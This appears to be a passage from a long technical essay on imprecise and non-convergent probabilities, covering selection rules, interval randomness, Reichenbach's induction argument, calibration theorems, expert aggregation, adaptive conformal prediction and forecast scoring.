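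However, the rule that selects 20,000 trials is much more reliable than this bound implies. The bound allows for chance error on all 100,000 trials, including the 80,000 that the rule skips. When each trial is a success or a failure, applying Hoeffding's inequality only to the first $m$ trials that the rule selects gives a sharper bound, $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. This bound remains valid when the rule depends on earlier outcomes, because the rule selects or skips each trial before its result is known.

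| Trials selected | Fierens's bound | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻²¹⁷ |
| 50,000 | 0.0008 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |
| 20,000 | 0.57 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 2,000 | 1.98 | 0.00009 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 0.16 |

Both bounds must be multiplied by the number of rules. By Hoeffding's bound, a search through 1,000 subgroups of 2,000 trials each has at most about a 9% chance of producing an error of five percentage points or more. With 500 trials in each subgroup, the bound is far above 1, so it is uninformative.

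Searching through many small subgroups can make a single constant probability look like a set of different ones. If someone divides 100,000 tosses of a fair coin into 1,000 groups of 100, the group with the most heads will typically have about 66 and the group with the fewest about 34. An analyst who reported only those two groups would seem to have found a pattern much like the trainee's 0.3 and 0.7. The trainee's pattern is credible because it comes from two simple rules that each select about 50,000 trials. An analyst who chooses rules after looking at the data has to account for every rule that could have been chosen, including those that nobody wrote down.

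Fierens and Fine's early theorems on visibility proved that suitable families of rules exist but did not show how to find one. Rego and Fine (2005), in *Estimation of Chaotic Probabilities*, gave a universal method for constructing a family that can make the set of probabilities visible. With high probability, the frequencies along the family's rules are also close to members of the set. Without this second guarantee, a family large enough to reveal every member could also produce many false patterns.

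### Vowels in job advertisements

Before they turned to selection rules, Fierens and Fine looked for a set of probabilities in the running frequency of a real record. For their 2001 paper, they collected about 12,000 job postings from the Internet, all from the first half of December 2000, and kept only the vowels, about 5.5 million letters. They treated a and u as one outcome, i and o as another, and e as a third, then cut the record into twenty consecutive blocks of 250,000 vowels.

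Within each block, Fierens and Fine followed the running frequencies of the three outcomes from the 1,000th vowel onward. They recorded the lowest and highest values of each frequency over the first nine blocks and over blocks 11 to 19. If one set of probabilities described the whole record, the two sets of ranges should have been about the same. They overlapped substantially but did not coincide. Fierens and Fine concluded that the frequencies varied considerably over time, and that predicting the later blocks from the first nine would require enlarging the estimated set of probabilities.

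This is weak evidence that modelling the vowels requires a set of probabilities. A posting contained about 460 vowels on average, so the first 1,000 vowels in a block came from two or three postings. One posting with an unusual vocabulary could therefore determine how far a region extended. Even if the vowels were independent, a frequency of 30% would have a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points after 1,000 vowels. Fierens and Fine planned to compare their method with a conventional random model of the same data, which could show how much of the mismatch between the two regions is due to chance.

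### Irregular totals and irregular subsequences

Fierens and Fine later judged their running-frequency approach inadequate, partly because of how betting strategies perform against it. Fröhlich and Williamson illustrate the problem with Cozman and Chrisman's two coins, which have chances of heads of 1/3 and 2/3. The running frequency of heads keeps moving between 4/9 and 1/2. A bookmaker who uses this range to price a ticket that pays €1 on heads would sell it at 50 cents and buy it at about 44 cents. A gambler who knows which coin is in use can buy when it is the 2/3 coin, gaining about 17 cents per toss on average, and sell when it is the 1/3 coin, gaining about 11 cents. The bookmaker therefore keeps losing money, even though the range accurately describes the frequency of heads over all tosses.

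This does not surprise Fröhlich and Williamson, who treat an overall frequency without a limit and hidden heterogeneity in subsequences as two separate ways a set of probabilities can show up in data. Which one matters depends on the decision. An insurer that covers every car in a city at a fixed premium depends on the overall accident rate. If drivers can buy cover by the day and do so only when the roads are icy, the insurer also needs to know the accident rate on those days.

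The total can be regular when subsequences are not, as the trainee's record shows. But the total cannot be irregular while the subsequences are regular in Fröhlich and Williamson's model, where the trials are independent and their chances are fixed in advance. In that model, the total can fail to settle only if the chances keep returning near at least two different values. For each of these values, some selection rule picks out trials whose frequency converges to it.

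An analyst may not find such a rule even if one exists. Finding one is easy with Cozman and Chrisman's coins because the stretches become so long. The rule "take the next toss if more than half of the last 100 were heads" soon selects almost only tosses of the 2/3 coin, and the analyst can use it without knowing the schedule. The trainee's chance can change on every trial, so an analyst using this rule would miss the pattern.

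Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for an event whose chances come from a given set, the cluster points of the running frequency can be any single value or closed interval between the lowest and highest chance. The size of the set therefore does not determine how the overall frequency behaves. With the same two coins, one schedule makes the frequency of heads settle at 0.4, another makes it settle at 0.6, and a third makes it swing between those values forever. All three are possible even if both coins are used infinitely often. The set does constrain what an analyst can find in subsequences, because no rule that selects trials by their number can take the frequency outside the range from 1/3 to 2/3 in the limit.

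### Randomness for interval forecasts

Gert de Cooman and Jasper De Bock defined randomness in terms of the gambler's success or failure. Their game has three players. Forecaster announces an interval for the chance of success on the next trial, Sceptic bets against it, and Reality reveals the outcome. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, Sceptic may pay 70 cents for a ticket that returns €1 on success, or sell one for 30 cents, but may not trade at prices in between.

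A sequence is random for Forecaster's intervals if no permitted strategy that an algorithm can carry out makes Sceptic arbitrarily rich without borrowing. This is the earlier betting test with infinitely many rounds. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2022) uses four versions of the definition, which differ in what counts as an implementable strategy and in how Sceptic has to become rich.

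With probability 1, the trainee's record is random for a constant interval from 0.3 to 0.7, because a ticket is always worth between 30 and 70 cents on average. It is not random for an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, because after each failure Sceptic can buy a ticket worth 70 cents for 60 cents, and can become arbitrarily rich by risking a small share of the capital each time. Widening an interval never makes a random sequence non-random, and every sequence is random for the interval from 0 to 1, where Sceptic has no bet that could win money. A good fit therefore means little unless the interval is narrow.

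A precise forecast that changes from trial to trial also fits the trainee's record. Forecaster can announce 0.3 after every success and 0.7 after every failure, and these forecasts are more informative than the constant interval. This leaves open whether intervals are ever necessary, or only stand in for a precise forecast that nobody has worked out yet.

De Cooman and De Bock found that for any interval of probabilities, there is a sequence that is random for that interval but not for any computable forecast whose intervals are all narrower by at least some fixed amount. A forecast is computable if an algorithm can calculate it to any accuracy. They concluded that randomness is inherently imprecise.

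Persiau and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on computability. For every interval of positive width, some precise forecast that changes within the interval fits exactly the same sequences as the interval does, but no algorithm can compute that forecast.

The equivalence is easiest to understand when the precise forecast always equals one end of the interval, say 0.3 or 0.7, in a pattern so irregular that no algorithm can correctly identify infinitely many of its terms. Suppose Sceptic makes a bet that the precise forecast permits but the interval does not, such as buying a ticket for 50 cents. The forecast for that trial must be 0.3, because 0.7 would not permit the bet, so each such bet identifies a term of the pattern. Since Sceptic's strategy is an algorithm with no access to the forecasts, it can produce these bets on only finitely many trials. After that, Sceptic makes only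 bets that the interval also permits, and so can become arbitrarily rich against one forecast only if the same strategy can do so against the other.

For the interval from 0 to 1, the result implies that a single precise forecast fits every possible sequence, including the doubling blocks. This forecast can be 0 or 1 on every trial and often wrong, because Sceptic cannot tell in advance which forecasts to bet against. An opponent who saw each forecast before betting would win easily. The equivalence therefore concerns what algorithms can exploit without seeing the forecasts, and does not provide a usable replacement for intervals. Persiau and colleagues favour computable models on practical grounds. If nobody can compute the precise forecast, a forecaster can issue the constant interval but not the precise forecast.

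### Cattaneo's objection

All this assumes that someone can find the right set of probabilities. Cattaneo (2017), in *Empirical Interpretation of Imprecise Probabilities*, argues that data can rarely identify one. In his example, someone draws one marble from each of a series of bags of black and white marbles. The share of black marbles in every bag lies within the same interval, and the task is to estimate the ends of that interval from the colours drawn.

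Cattaneo proves that we can know in advance how many draws each candidate interval needs for a reliable estimate only if no two candidates overlap. If the interval for the share of black marbles must be either 10–20% or 50–60%, we can eventually tell which is right from the frequency of black marbles drawn. If the candidates are 30–70% and 40–60%, a frequency of 50% fits both, and we may never be able to tell which is right, even with more draws. The same condition applies if all the draws come from one bag whose share of black marbles is unknown. If any interval is allowed as a candidate, 0–100% fits all possible data.

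Cattaneo shows that one can estimate the lowest and highest shares among the bags actually used only if all the candidate intervals are single points. To see why, suppose someone tosses a fair coin before each draw and uses a bag with 30% black marbles on heads and one with 70% on tails. Each draw is black with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, independently of the others, exactly as if every bag were half black. A reliable method would have to give a lowest share of 30% for the two mixed bags and 50% for the half-black bags, although the data have the same distribution in both cases.

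Cattaneo makes an exception for incomplete data. If 30% of outcomes are successes, 60% are failures and the remaining 10% are always missing, the overall chance of success is between 30% and 40%. More data of the same kind can make estimates of the ends of this interval more accurate, but cannot narrow it.

The best reply is that a chaotic probability model is meant for a different task, and Cattaneo mentions it as a different kind of model. Visibility is always relative to a particular family of rules, a tolerance and a finite number of trials. Fierens expects only a coarse-grained description of the source, whose level of detail depends on the chosen rules and functions. When coin tosses determine the bags, every rule that uses only past colours gives a frequency near 50%, so the analyst reports 50%. This is the right forecast for anyone who knows only the past colours, even though it doesn't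 reflect the difference between the bags.

On this reply, the analyst no longer claims to recover the whole set that produced the data. Selection rules can show that the chances differed, but not that they were all the same. The analyst can still estimate the average chance over the trials each rule selects, and Fierens's bound applies to that average however the chances changed. The remaining variation matters if someone else can see more than the analyst. For example, a gambler who could see the bags would win steadily against an analyst who priced every draw at 50 cents.

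## Forecasting outcomes that have no limiting frequency

An analyst who cannot assume that frequencies have a limit may still have to forecast the next outcome. The simplest method is to use the share of past trials that succeeded as the chance of success on the next one. Hans Reichenbach's well-known defence of this rule, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, depends on limits.

### Reichenbach's wager

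David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove that induction works without assuming that it does. Reichenbach agreed, but thought that induction could be justified without such a proof, just as a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient can justify operating if nothing else could help. He took the aim of induction to be finding series of events whose frequency converges to a limit. The running frequency converges to the limit by definition if there is one, and if there is none, no other rule would find one either.

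This argument does not favor the observed frequency over every other estimate. Reichenbach conceded that a rule that adds a correction to the observed frequency will also find the limit, as long as the correction shrinks to zero. For example, a rule could add 30 percentage points for the first million trials and nothing afterwards. Reichenbach preferred to add nothing because he considered that the least risky choice, but he did not think the choice mattered much, since all these rules converge to the same value. However, it matters a great deal if the record ends while the correction is still large.

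Reichenbach also conceded that the world might be too disorderly to contain any limits. He called a world predictable if we can construct series in it that have a limit. On the doubling blocks, where the frequency of success has no limit, forecasting the running frequency gives an average squared error of about 0.222, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Betting on whichever outcome has been more common so far fails for the first third of every block. But an analyst who predicts that each outcome will repeat the previous one is wrong only 19 times in the first 1,048,575 trials, once at each change of block.

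The doubling blocks are still predictable in Reichenbach's sense, because the event "this outcome is the same as the last one" has a limiting frequency of 1. A forecaster can find this limit by applying the rule to repetitions instead of successes, but the rule doesn't specify what to count. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proposed applying induction to forecasting methods by following those with the best track records.

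### Errors that average out without a limit

A forecaster can be right on average even when the frequency has no limit. Cozman and Chrisman's two coins again provide an example. Someone tosses the 1/3 coin for the first half of each stretch and the 2/3 coin for the second half, and each stretch is twice as long as the last. A forecaster who knows which coin is in use announces its chance of heads before each toss. The frequency of heads keeps moving between about 4/9, halfway through a stretch, and about 1/2, at its end. The average forecast also keeps moving, but the difference between it and the frequency shrinks to zero.

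Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Let $p_i$ be the forecast for trial $i$, which the forecaster calculates from a single probability distribution over the whole sequence, given everything known before the trial. Let $s_i$ be 1 if a selection rule picks trial $i$ and 0 if it does not. Then, with probability 1 under the forecaster's own distribution, if the rule picks infinitely many trials,

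$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,(x_i - p_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^n s_i} \to 0.$$

Neither the frequency of success on the selected trials nor the average forecast has to converge. The theorem holds because, if the forecaster's distribution is right, each error $x_i - p_i$ has an expected value of zero given the past, so the errors partly cancel. Over $m$ selected trials their total is typically no larger than $\sqrt m/2$, so after 10,000 selected trials the average error is typically at most about half a percentage point.

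The weakness of Dawid's result is that it holds only under the forecaster's own distribution. The forecaster must be certain of being right on average, and remain certain even if 80% of daily temperatures turn out to be above the median forecast. Dawid considered this a paradox, since real forecasts are rarely well calibrated and no realistic forecaster would be so confident. Belot's objection to Bayesian certainty, three decades later, stems from the same weakness.

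Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk removed the forecaster's beliefs from the theorem by turning it into a betting test. The forecasts and outcomes can come from any source. *Predictions as statements and decisions* states that a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and never risks bankruptcy can become infinitely rich if the average of $x_i - p_i$ does not tend to zero. In this sense, forecasts are well made if nobody who bets at their odds becomes rich.

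Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, give a short proof. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the bettor stakes a fixed fraction of the capital on every trial, so that the capital after $n$ trials is the product of the factors $1 + \varepsilon(x_i - p_i)$. If it is still below $C$, then

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - p_i) \le \frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon n} + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $C = 20$ and 100,000 trials, the right-hand side is 0.013. Either the bettor has multiplied the capital by 20, or successes have exceeded the forecasts by at most 1.3 percentage points on average. A second account with the opposite bets covers forecasts that are too high. Spreading the capital over smaller and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ forces the average error to zero. *On a simple strategy weakly forcing the strong law of large numbers* (Kumon and Takemura, 2005) needs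 only one account, with stakes proportional to the average error so far. The bettor's capital then grows without bound if the average error keeps exceeding $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ by some fixed proportion. After 100,000 trials, this threshold is about 1.1 percentage points.

Forecasting the running frequency fails this test on the doubling blocks. The forecasts are too low throughout every block of successes and too high throughout every block of failures, and the average error keeps swinging between about −15 and +15 percentage points.

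But the test can be too easy to pass. Vovk and colleagues describe a forecaster who announces 100% whenever the errors so far add up to more than zero and 0% whenever they add up to less. The total error then never exceeds 1 in size, whatever the outcomes. Suppose this forecaster also announces 0% when the total is zero, and the outcomes alternate, starting with a success. Every forecast is then wrong, but the errors cancel in pairs. To detect this, one has to check the 0% forecasts and the 100% forecasts separately.

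### No fixed method is calibrated on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if the event occurs on about 30% of the trials with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast value that is used regularly. Dawid's theorem implies that forecasters must expect to be calibrated, since selecting the trials with a forecast near 30% is a selection rule. Dawid doubted that any distribution could produce calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence, but did not rule it out.

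Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecasting method is calibrated for every possible process. Suppose the probability of rain depends on the forecast $p$ but always differs from it. For example, it could be $p + 1/2$ if $p$ is at most 1/2 and $p - 1/2$ if $p$ is higher. Among days with a given forecast, the frequency of rain then approaches a value 50 percentage points away from that forecast.

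Dawid published a version without chance, in which the event occurs exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The event's frequency is then 100% among trials with forecasts below 50% and 0% among the rest. At least one of these two groups is infinite, and in that group the average forecast differs from the frequency by at least 50 points.

The argument applies to any method that calculates one forecast from the past, but only when outcomes depend on the forecast, as they can when people react to it. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a traffic jam at 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise, they behave much like Dawid's adversary.

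### Randomising the forecast

The adversary cannot prevent calibration if it has to choose each outcome before it knows the forecast. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can then be calibrated on every sequence. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not the current random draw.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, reports that journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", so that seven years passed between the technical report and publication. Hart's own proof, from 1995, uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem:

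1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal intervals and allow only their midpoints as forecasts. Measure the calibration error by the average distance between each forecast and the frequency that followed it, weighted by how often the forecaster used it.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of the event on each trial and announce the nearest midpoint. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the error.
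3. Over $T$ trials, chance adds at most $\frac12\sqrt{N/T}$ on average. If $T$ is at least $N^3$, this is also at most $1/(2N)$, so the expected error is at most $1/N$.
4. There is therefore a good reply to every strategy of the adversary. By the minimax theorem, in a finite game with random choices, there must also be one strategy that does equally well against all of them.

Reducing the expected error to 10 percentage points takes 1,000 trials, and reducing it to 1 point takes a million. The proof shows that a strategy exists but does not construct one.

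Explicit methods randomise between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose there have been 6 more events after forecasts of 30% than those forecasts implied, and 3 fewer after forecasts of 40%. The forecaster announces 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. An event would widen the gap between actual and implied events if the forecast was 30% and narrow it if the forecast was 40%, and a non-event would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the effects nearly cancel on average. The sum of the squared gaps, now 45, rises by an expected 0.8 if the event occurs and by 0.5 if it does not. If the forecaster announced 30% for certain, the adversary could raise the sum by 8.9. Unless some forecast has no gap, there are always two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has been too low and the higher too high, because forecasts of 0% cannot be too high and forecasts of 100% cannot be too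 low.

Hart's result means that the total calibration error over $T$ trials, which is $T$ times the average, need not grow faster than $T^{2/3}$. This exponent stood for more than two decades until Dagan and colleagues reduced it by an unspecified amount in 2025. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit value, about 0.663. According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026), the best lower bound has an exponent of about 0.544. Ignoring constant factors, the total error over a million trials would be about 10,000 for the classical result, 9,500 for the new one and 1,800 for the lower bound. The recent progress matters for theory but hardly changes how long a forecaster must wait for the average error to become small.

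Randomising the forecast does not help with the drivers, because they see the published forecast before they choose a road and can respond to the random draw itself. Dawid's argument therefore applies again.

### Testing with limited precision

Dawid's adversary treats a forecast of 49.999% very differently from one of 50%. Vovk and colleagues show that a forecaster does not need to randomise if the tests cannot change so abruptly between nearby forecasts. Suppose that before each forecast the bettor must announce a stake $S(p)$ for every possible forecast $p$, and that $S(p)$ is continuous in $p$. A positive stake wins if the event occurs, and a negative one wins if it does not. The forecaster announces a value of $p$ where the stake is zero, if there is one. Otherwise, by continuity, the stake is positive everywhere or negative everywhere, and the forecaster announces 100% or 0% respectively.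 The bettor then cannot gain, whatever the outcome.

To turn this into a practical method, Vovk and colleagues use a stake that adds up past errors, with the most weight on errors from forecasts close to $p$. The forecaster then announces the value around which past errors cancel. They tried the method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule, which closely follows the running frequency. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule still gave about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the method's forecasts rose again but lingered near 50%.

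Against Dawid's adversary, the forecasts of such a method approach 50%. Events still occur only after forecasts just below 50%, but an observer who can read forecasts to only a limited number of decimal places sees forecasts of 50% and an event on about half the trials. A forecast of 50% is reasonable for the road.

A similar relaxation leads to faster guarantees. The calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a deterministic method that keeps this distance below $2\sqrt T + 1$ on every sequence. Over a million trials, that is an average change of at most about 0.2 percentage points per forecast. Ji and Gu proved, with some ideas from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, that no method can do better than order $\sqrt T$. Their proof uses an adversary that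 changes the chance of the event in response to the accumulated error, which penalizes a forecaster for shading later forecasts slightly to offset past errors. Independent fair coin tosses are not hard enough to prove the bound, because they leave the forecaster free to do this.

Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, also relies on continuity. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that no one has had time to check, such as the claim that a distant digit of π is odd. The probabilities act as prices in a market, and no trader with an efficient algorithm and bounded losses may be able to make unlimited profits. Traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. If each claim in a series is true exactly when its own price is below 50%, the prices approach 50%.

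When frequencies have no limit, logical induction gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose infinitely many claims in a series receive prices between 30% and 40%. If the share of these claims that are true converges, its limit lies between 30% and 40%. If it does not converge, at least one of its cluster points lies in that range. The share could therefore swing between 5% and 90% forever, since it passes through 30–40% on the way. The guarantee is weak because a claim can take very long to check, and a trader with limited funds cannot keep betting while earlier bets are unresolved. If the truth of each claim becomes known before the next bet, the average difference between price and truth tends to zero, even if the frequency of true claims never settles. An evaluator who learns of failures within a day is closer to this case than one who waits months for user complaints.

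### Combining several forecasters

Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. If successes and failures strictly alternate, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of success is calibrated, even though a better forecaster could predict every outcome. A different kind of guarantee is about how well a forecaster does relative to rivals, which researchers call experts and which can be people, statistical models or simple rules.

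Suppose there are $N$ experts, and each forecast receives a loss between 0 and 1 once the outcome is known, such as its squared error. The standard method gives each expert a weight of $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a number that sets how quickly poor experts lose influence. It then announces the weighted average of their forecasts. On every possible sequence, after $T$ rounds,

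$$\text{total loss} - \text{loss of the best expert} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left-hand side is called the regret. The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at $N$ and never falls below the best expert's weight. Each loss the method incurs shrinks this sum, so its total loss cannot greatly exceed the best expert's. With the best choice of $\eta$, the bound becomes $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$. For 10 experts and 100,000 rounds, this is about 339, or 0.003 a round. The bound is stronger for squared error, where setting $\eta = 1/2$ keeps the regret below $2\ln N$, or about 4.6 for 10 experts, however many rounds there are.

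A combined forecast can have low regret and still be poor if all the experts are poor. Suppose the ten experts always forecast 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and the outcomes are the doubling blocks. After 1,048,575 trials, the best expert has a total squared error of about 233,000, and the combined forecast can do as badly without violating the guarantee. If we add an eleventh expert who always expects the last outcome to repeat, the combined forecast's total loss cannot exceed 25. Adding one good expert makes far more difference than any improvement in the method of combining forecasts. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of experts, so it is usually worth including rules that seem unlikely to succeed.

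The bound also compares the method with a single expert over the whole record, but the best expert may change when conditions change. One remedy is to treat every possible schedule of switches between experts as a separate expert. With 10 experts, 100,000 rounds and up to five switches, there are roughly $e^{67}$ schedules, and the bound rises from 0.003 to about 0.018 per round. The bound is still small, but it grows with the number of switches, and the guarantee becomes useless if the best expert changes every few rounds.

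Regret is also limited when people react to forecasts, because it compares the experts on the outcomes that occurred, and following another expert might have changed those outcomes. An expert who forecast a traffic jam on an empty road gets a poor score even if the road was empty only because drivers heeded a warning.

### Prediction sets for any sequence

Sometimes a user needs a range of plausible outcomes instead of a probability. Suppose an electricity supplier predicts demand each hour and publishes an interval that should contain the actual demand 90% of the time. If the hours were exchangeable, the supplier could set the interval's width from past errors, a method called conformal prediction. When demand patterns keep changing, past errors may be a poor guide to future ones.

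In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the width after every outcome. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that adjusts a threshold $q_t$ directly. The interval contains every value within $q_t$ of the prediction. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the actual value falls outside it and 0 otherwise, and let $\alpha$ be the target rate of misses. The update is

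$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a miss and falls by 0.005 after a hit, so nine hits cancel one miss. If prediction errors always lie between 0 and $B$, and the first threshold does too, then on every sequence

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^T (e_t - \alpha)\right| \le \frac{B + \eta}{\eta}.$$

This holds because the threshold's total movement after $T$ rounds is exactly $\eta$ times the sum on the left, which counts excess misses, and the threshold cannot move far outside the range from 0 to $B$. Above $B$, the interval contains every possible value, so there are no misses and the threshold falls. Below 0, the interval is empty, so every outcome is a miss and the threshold rises.

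If the supplier measures errors as a share of total capacity, $B$ is 1 and the bound is 21. Over 10,000 hours there will be between 979 and 1,021 misses, whatever happens to demand. The frequency of misses converges to 10% even if nothing else in the record does, because the supplier controls the width of the intervals.

This guarantee does not make the intervals useful. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that uninformative sets can have correct long-run coverage, and that such coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. A supplier who published "any amount" for nine hours of every ten and an empty interval for the tenth would miss exactly 10% of the time. The adaptive method behaves almost the same way when $\eta$ is very large. With $\eta = 10$ the bound falls to 1.1, but the threshold rises by 9 after each miss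 and falls by 1 after each hit, so the interval contains every possible value in at least eight of every ten hours.

Recent work has examined how much the guarantee reduces the usefulness of predictions. In 2025, Angelopoulos and colleagues studied a more general property called gradient equilibrium. Liu (2026) notes in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* that, for prediction sets, gradient equilibrium means that the miss rate converges to its target, and that it does not determine how large the sets must be.

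Gui and colleagues consider a supplier who protects against arbitrary changes when the data are in fact independent and identically distributed. Even if the supplier knew the perfect threshold, the number of misses over 100,000 hours would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 95. The adaptive method in the example keeps that number within 21 of its target. It can do this only by repeatedly moving away from the perfect threshold, so the chance of a miss in any hour keeps fluctuating around 10%.

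If the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, a method can stay within it on every sequence and still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor. A limit that grows more slowly reduces accuracy. The best method uses ordinary conformal sets and overrides them only when the count of misses is about to break the limit. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps does worse because it moves the threshold after every outcome, whether or not the limit is near. For the supplier, a limit that grows like $\sqrt T$ is the sensible choice unless a small excess of misses would be very expensive.

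Liu studies an inspector who lists the possible faults for each part. If a fault occurs that isn't on the list, it must be repaired immediately, and the repair budget grows by one repair for every ten parts. The number of misses can therefore never exceed a tenth of the number of parts so far. The first nine lists have to include every possible fault, since even one miss would exceed the budget. Later lists must also be longer than they would otherwise be, even if the inspector knows the distribution of faults perfectly. Under some regularity conditions, the smallest possible total extra length over $T$ parts grows only like $\ln T$ if the inspector plans for a known final part. It grows like $\sqrt T$ if the total may be judged at its worst moment in hindsight. In both cases, the average extra length per list tends to zero.

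### Which processes allow learning

The guarantees for experts and prediction sets hold on every sequence because they are weak. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2021), Steve Hanneke studied a stronger guarantee, that a learner's average error tends to zero. On each trial, the learner sees an input and predicts an outcome, which a fixed but unknown rule determines from the input. The inputs can come from any random process, with or without limiting frequencies. Hanneke asked which processes allow a single learner to achieve this guarantee for every rule.

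Whether a learner can forecast well without seeing any outcomes after training depends on upper frequencies. For any sequence of sets of inputs, each contained in the one before and with no input common to all of them, the expected upper frequency with which inputs fall in these sets must tend to zero. In other words, a substantial share of the inputs must not keep falling in parts of the input space that the process has hardly visited before. Processes with finitely many possible inputs always satisfy this condition, even if the frequencies of those inputs never settle.

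A learner that continues to see outcomes needs a weaker condition. For every way of dividing the possible inputs into an infinite list of separate categories, the number of categories that appear in the first $T$ trials must grow more slowly than $T$. Hanneke proved that this condition is necessary, and Moïse Blanchard proved in 2022 that it is also sufficient when losses are bounded.

Suppose an AI system receives one kind of request until a new kind replaces it, and each kind lasts twice as long as the one before. Whether the system fails depends only on the kind of request. If a predictor of these failures stops learning after the tenth kind, it has no information about later kinds, which soon make up almost all the requests. A predictor that keeps learning needs to be wrong only once for each new kind, or about 20 times in the first million requests. But if every request were of a new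 kind, no method could learn from past outcomes to predict the next one.

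## Scoring forecasters when frequencies do not settle

An average score can fail to settle for the same reason as a frequency. The most common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, $(p-x)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $x$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives success a 50% chance on every trial of the doubling blocks and another always gives it 70%. The 50% forecaster's average score is always 0.25. The 70% forecaster's average keeps moving between about 0.22, after each block of successes, and 0.36, after each block of failures. The lead changes in every block, so neither forecaster is better in the long run.

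The comparison still has a definite answer after any given number of trials. The 70% forecaster is ahead by 0.028 after 127 trials and behind by 0.107 after 255. A score on a record like this describes performance on a particular finite set of trials, so an evaluator has to report which trials the set included and why it ended where it did.

### Calibration on the trials that matter

Forecasts can be useful without reference to a limit. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a finite set of forecasts calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occurred. Someone who cares equally about every event in a group can work out the total gain or loss from this number alone, without knowing which events occurred.

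In Höltgen's example, a person decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 1, and getting wet without one is a loss of 3. If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $1-p$ with an umbrella and $3p$ without, so carrying one is better whenever $p$ is above 25%.

Suppose the forecast is 10% on 60 days and 60% on 40. If the forecasts are calibrated on both groups, it rains on 6 of the 60 days and 24 of the 40. The person gets wet 6 times, for a loss of 18, and carries an umbrella on 16 dry days, for a loss of 16. The total loss of 34 is exactly what the forecasts implied in advance. Always carrying an umbrella would have led to a loss of 70, and never carrying one to a loss of 90.

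Calibration on all 100 days together would not be enough. If it had rained on 18 of the 60 days and 12 of the 40, the total would still have been 30, as forecast. But following the forecasts would have cost 82, more than always carrying an umbrella. The forecasts have to be calibrated separately on the days when the person carries an umbrella and the days when they do not. If wind makes umbrellas less useful, calibration also has to be checked separately on windy days.

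Calibration also does not make a forecast informative. A forecaster who announces 30% every day is calibrated on the same 100 days, but leads the person to carry an umbrella every day, at a cost of 70. Juan Perdomo and Benjamin Recht argued in 2025 that calibration means little beyond giving forecasts a shared interpretation. Höltgen replies that calibration lets people predict the results of different policies and choose between them. The example supports this reply only for policies that use the same groups. Predicting the result of every possible sequence of daily choices would require perfect forecasts.

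Past calibration is evidence of future calibration if the past and future trials are like random samples from one population. Höltgen shows that, among all samples of $d$ trials, at most a share $e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$ have an average calibration error at least $\varepsilon$ below the population's. If the forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average in the population, at most 10.5% of samples of 200 trials show an error of 5 points or less, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500. The bound is useful for checking a random sample of this month's trials, but it does not apply to next month's trials, because they were not in the population sampled.

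### Passing a test without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also do well by knowing how the evaluator will test the forecasts. Earlier examples include a forecaster who keeps the total error near zero by announcing 0% or 100%, and Foster and Vohra's method, which passes calibration tests by randomising.

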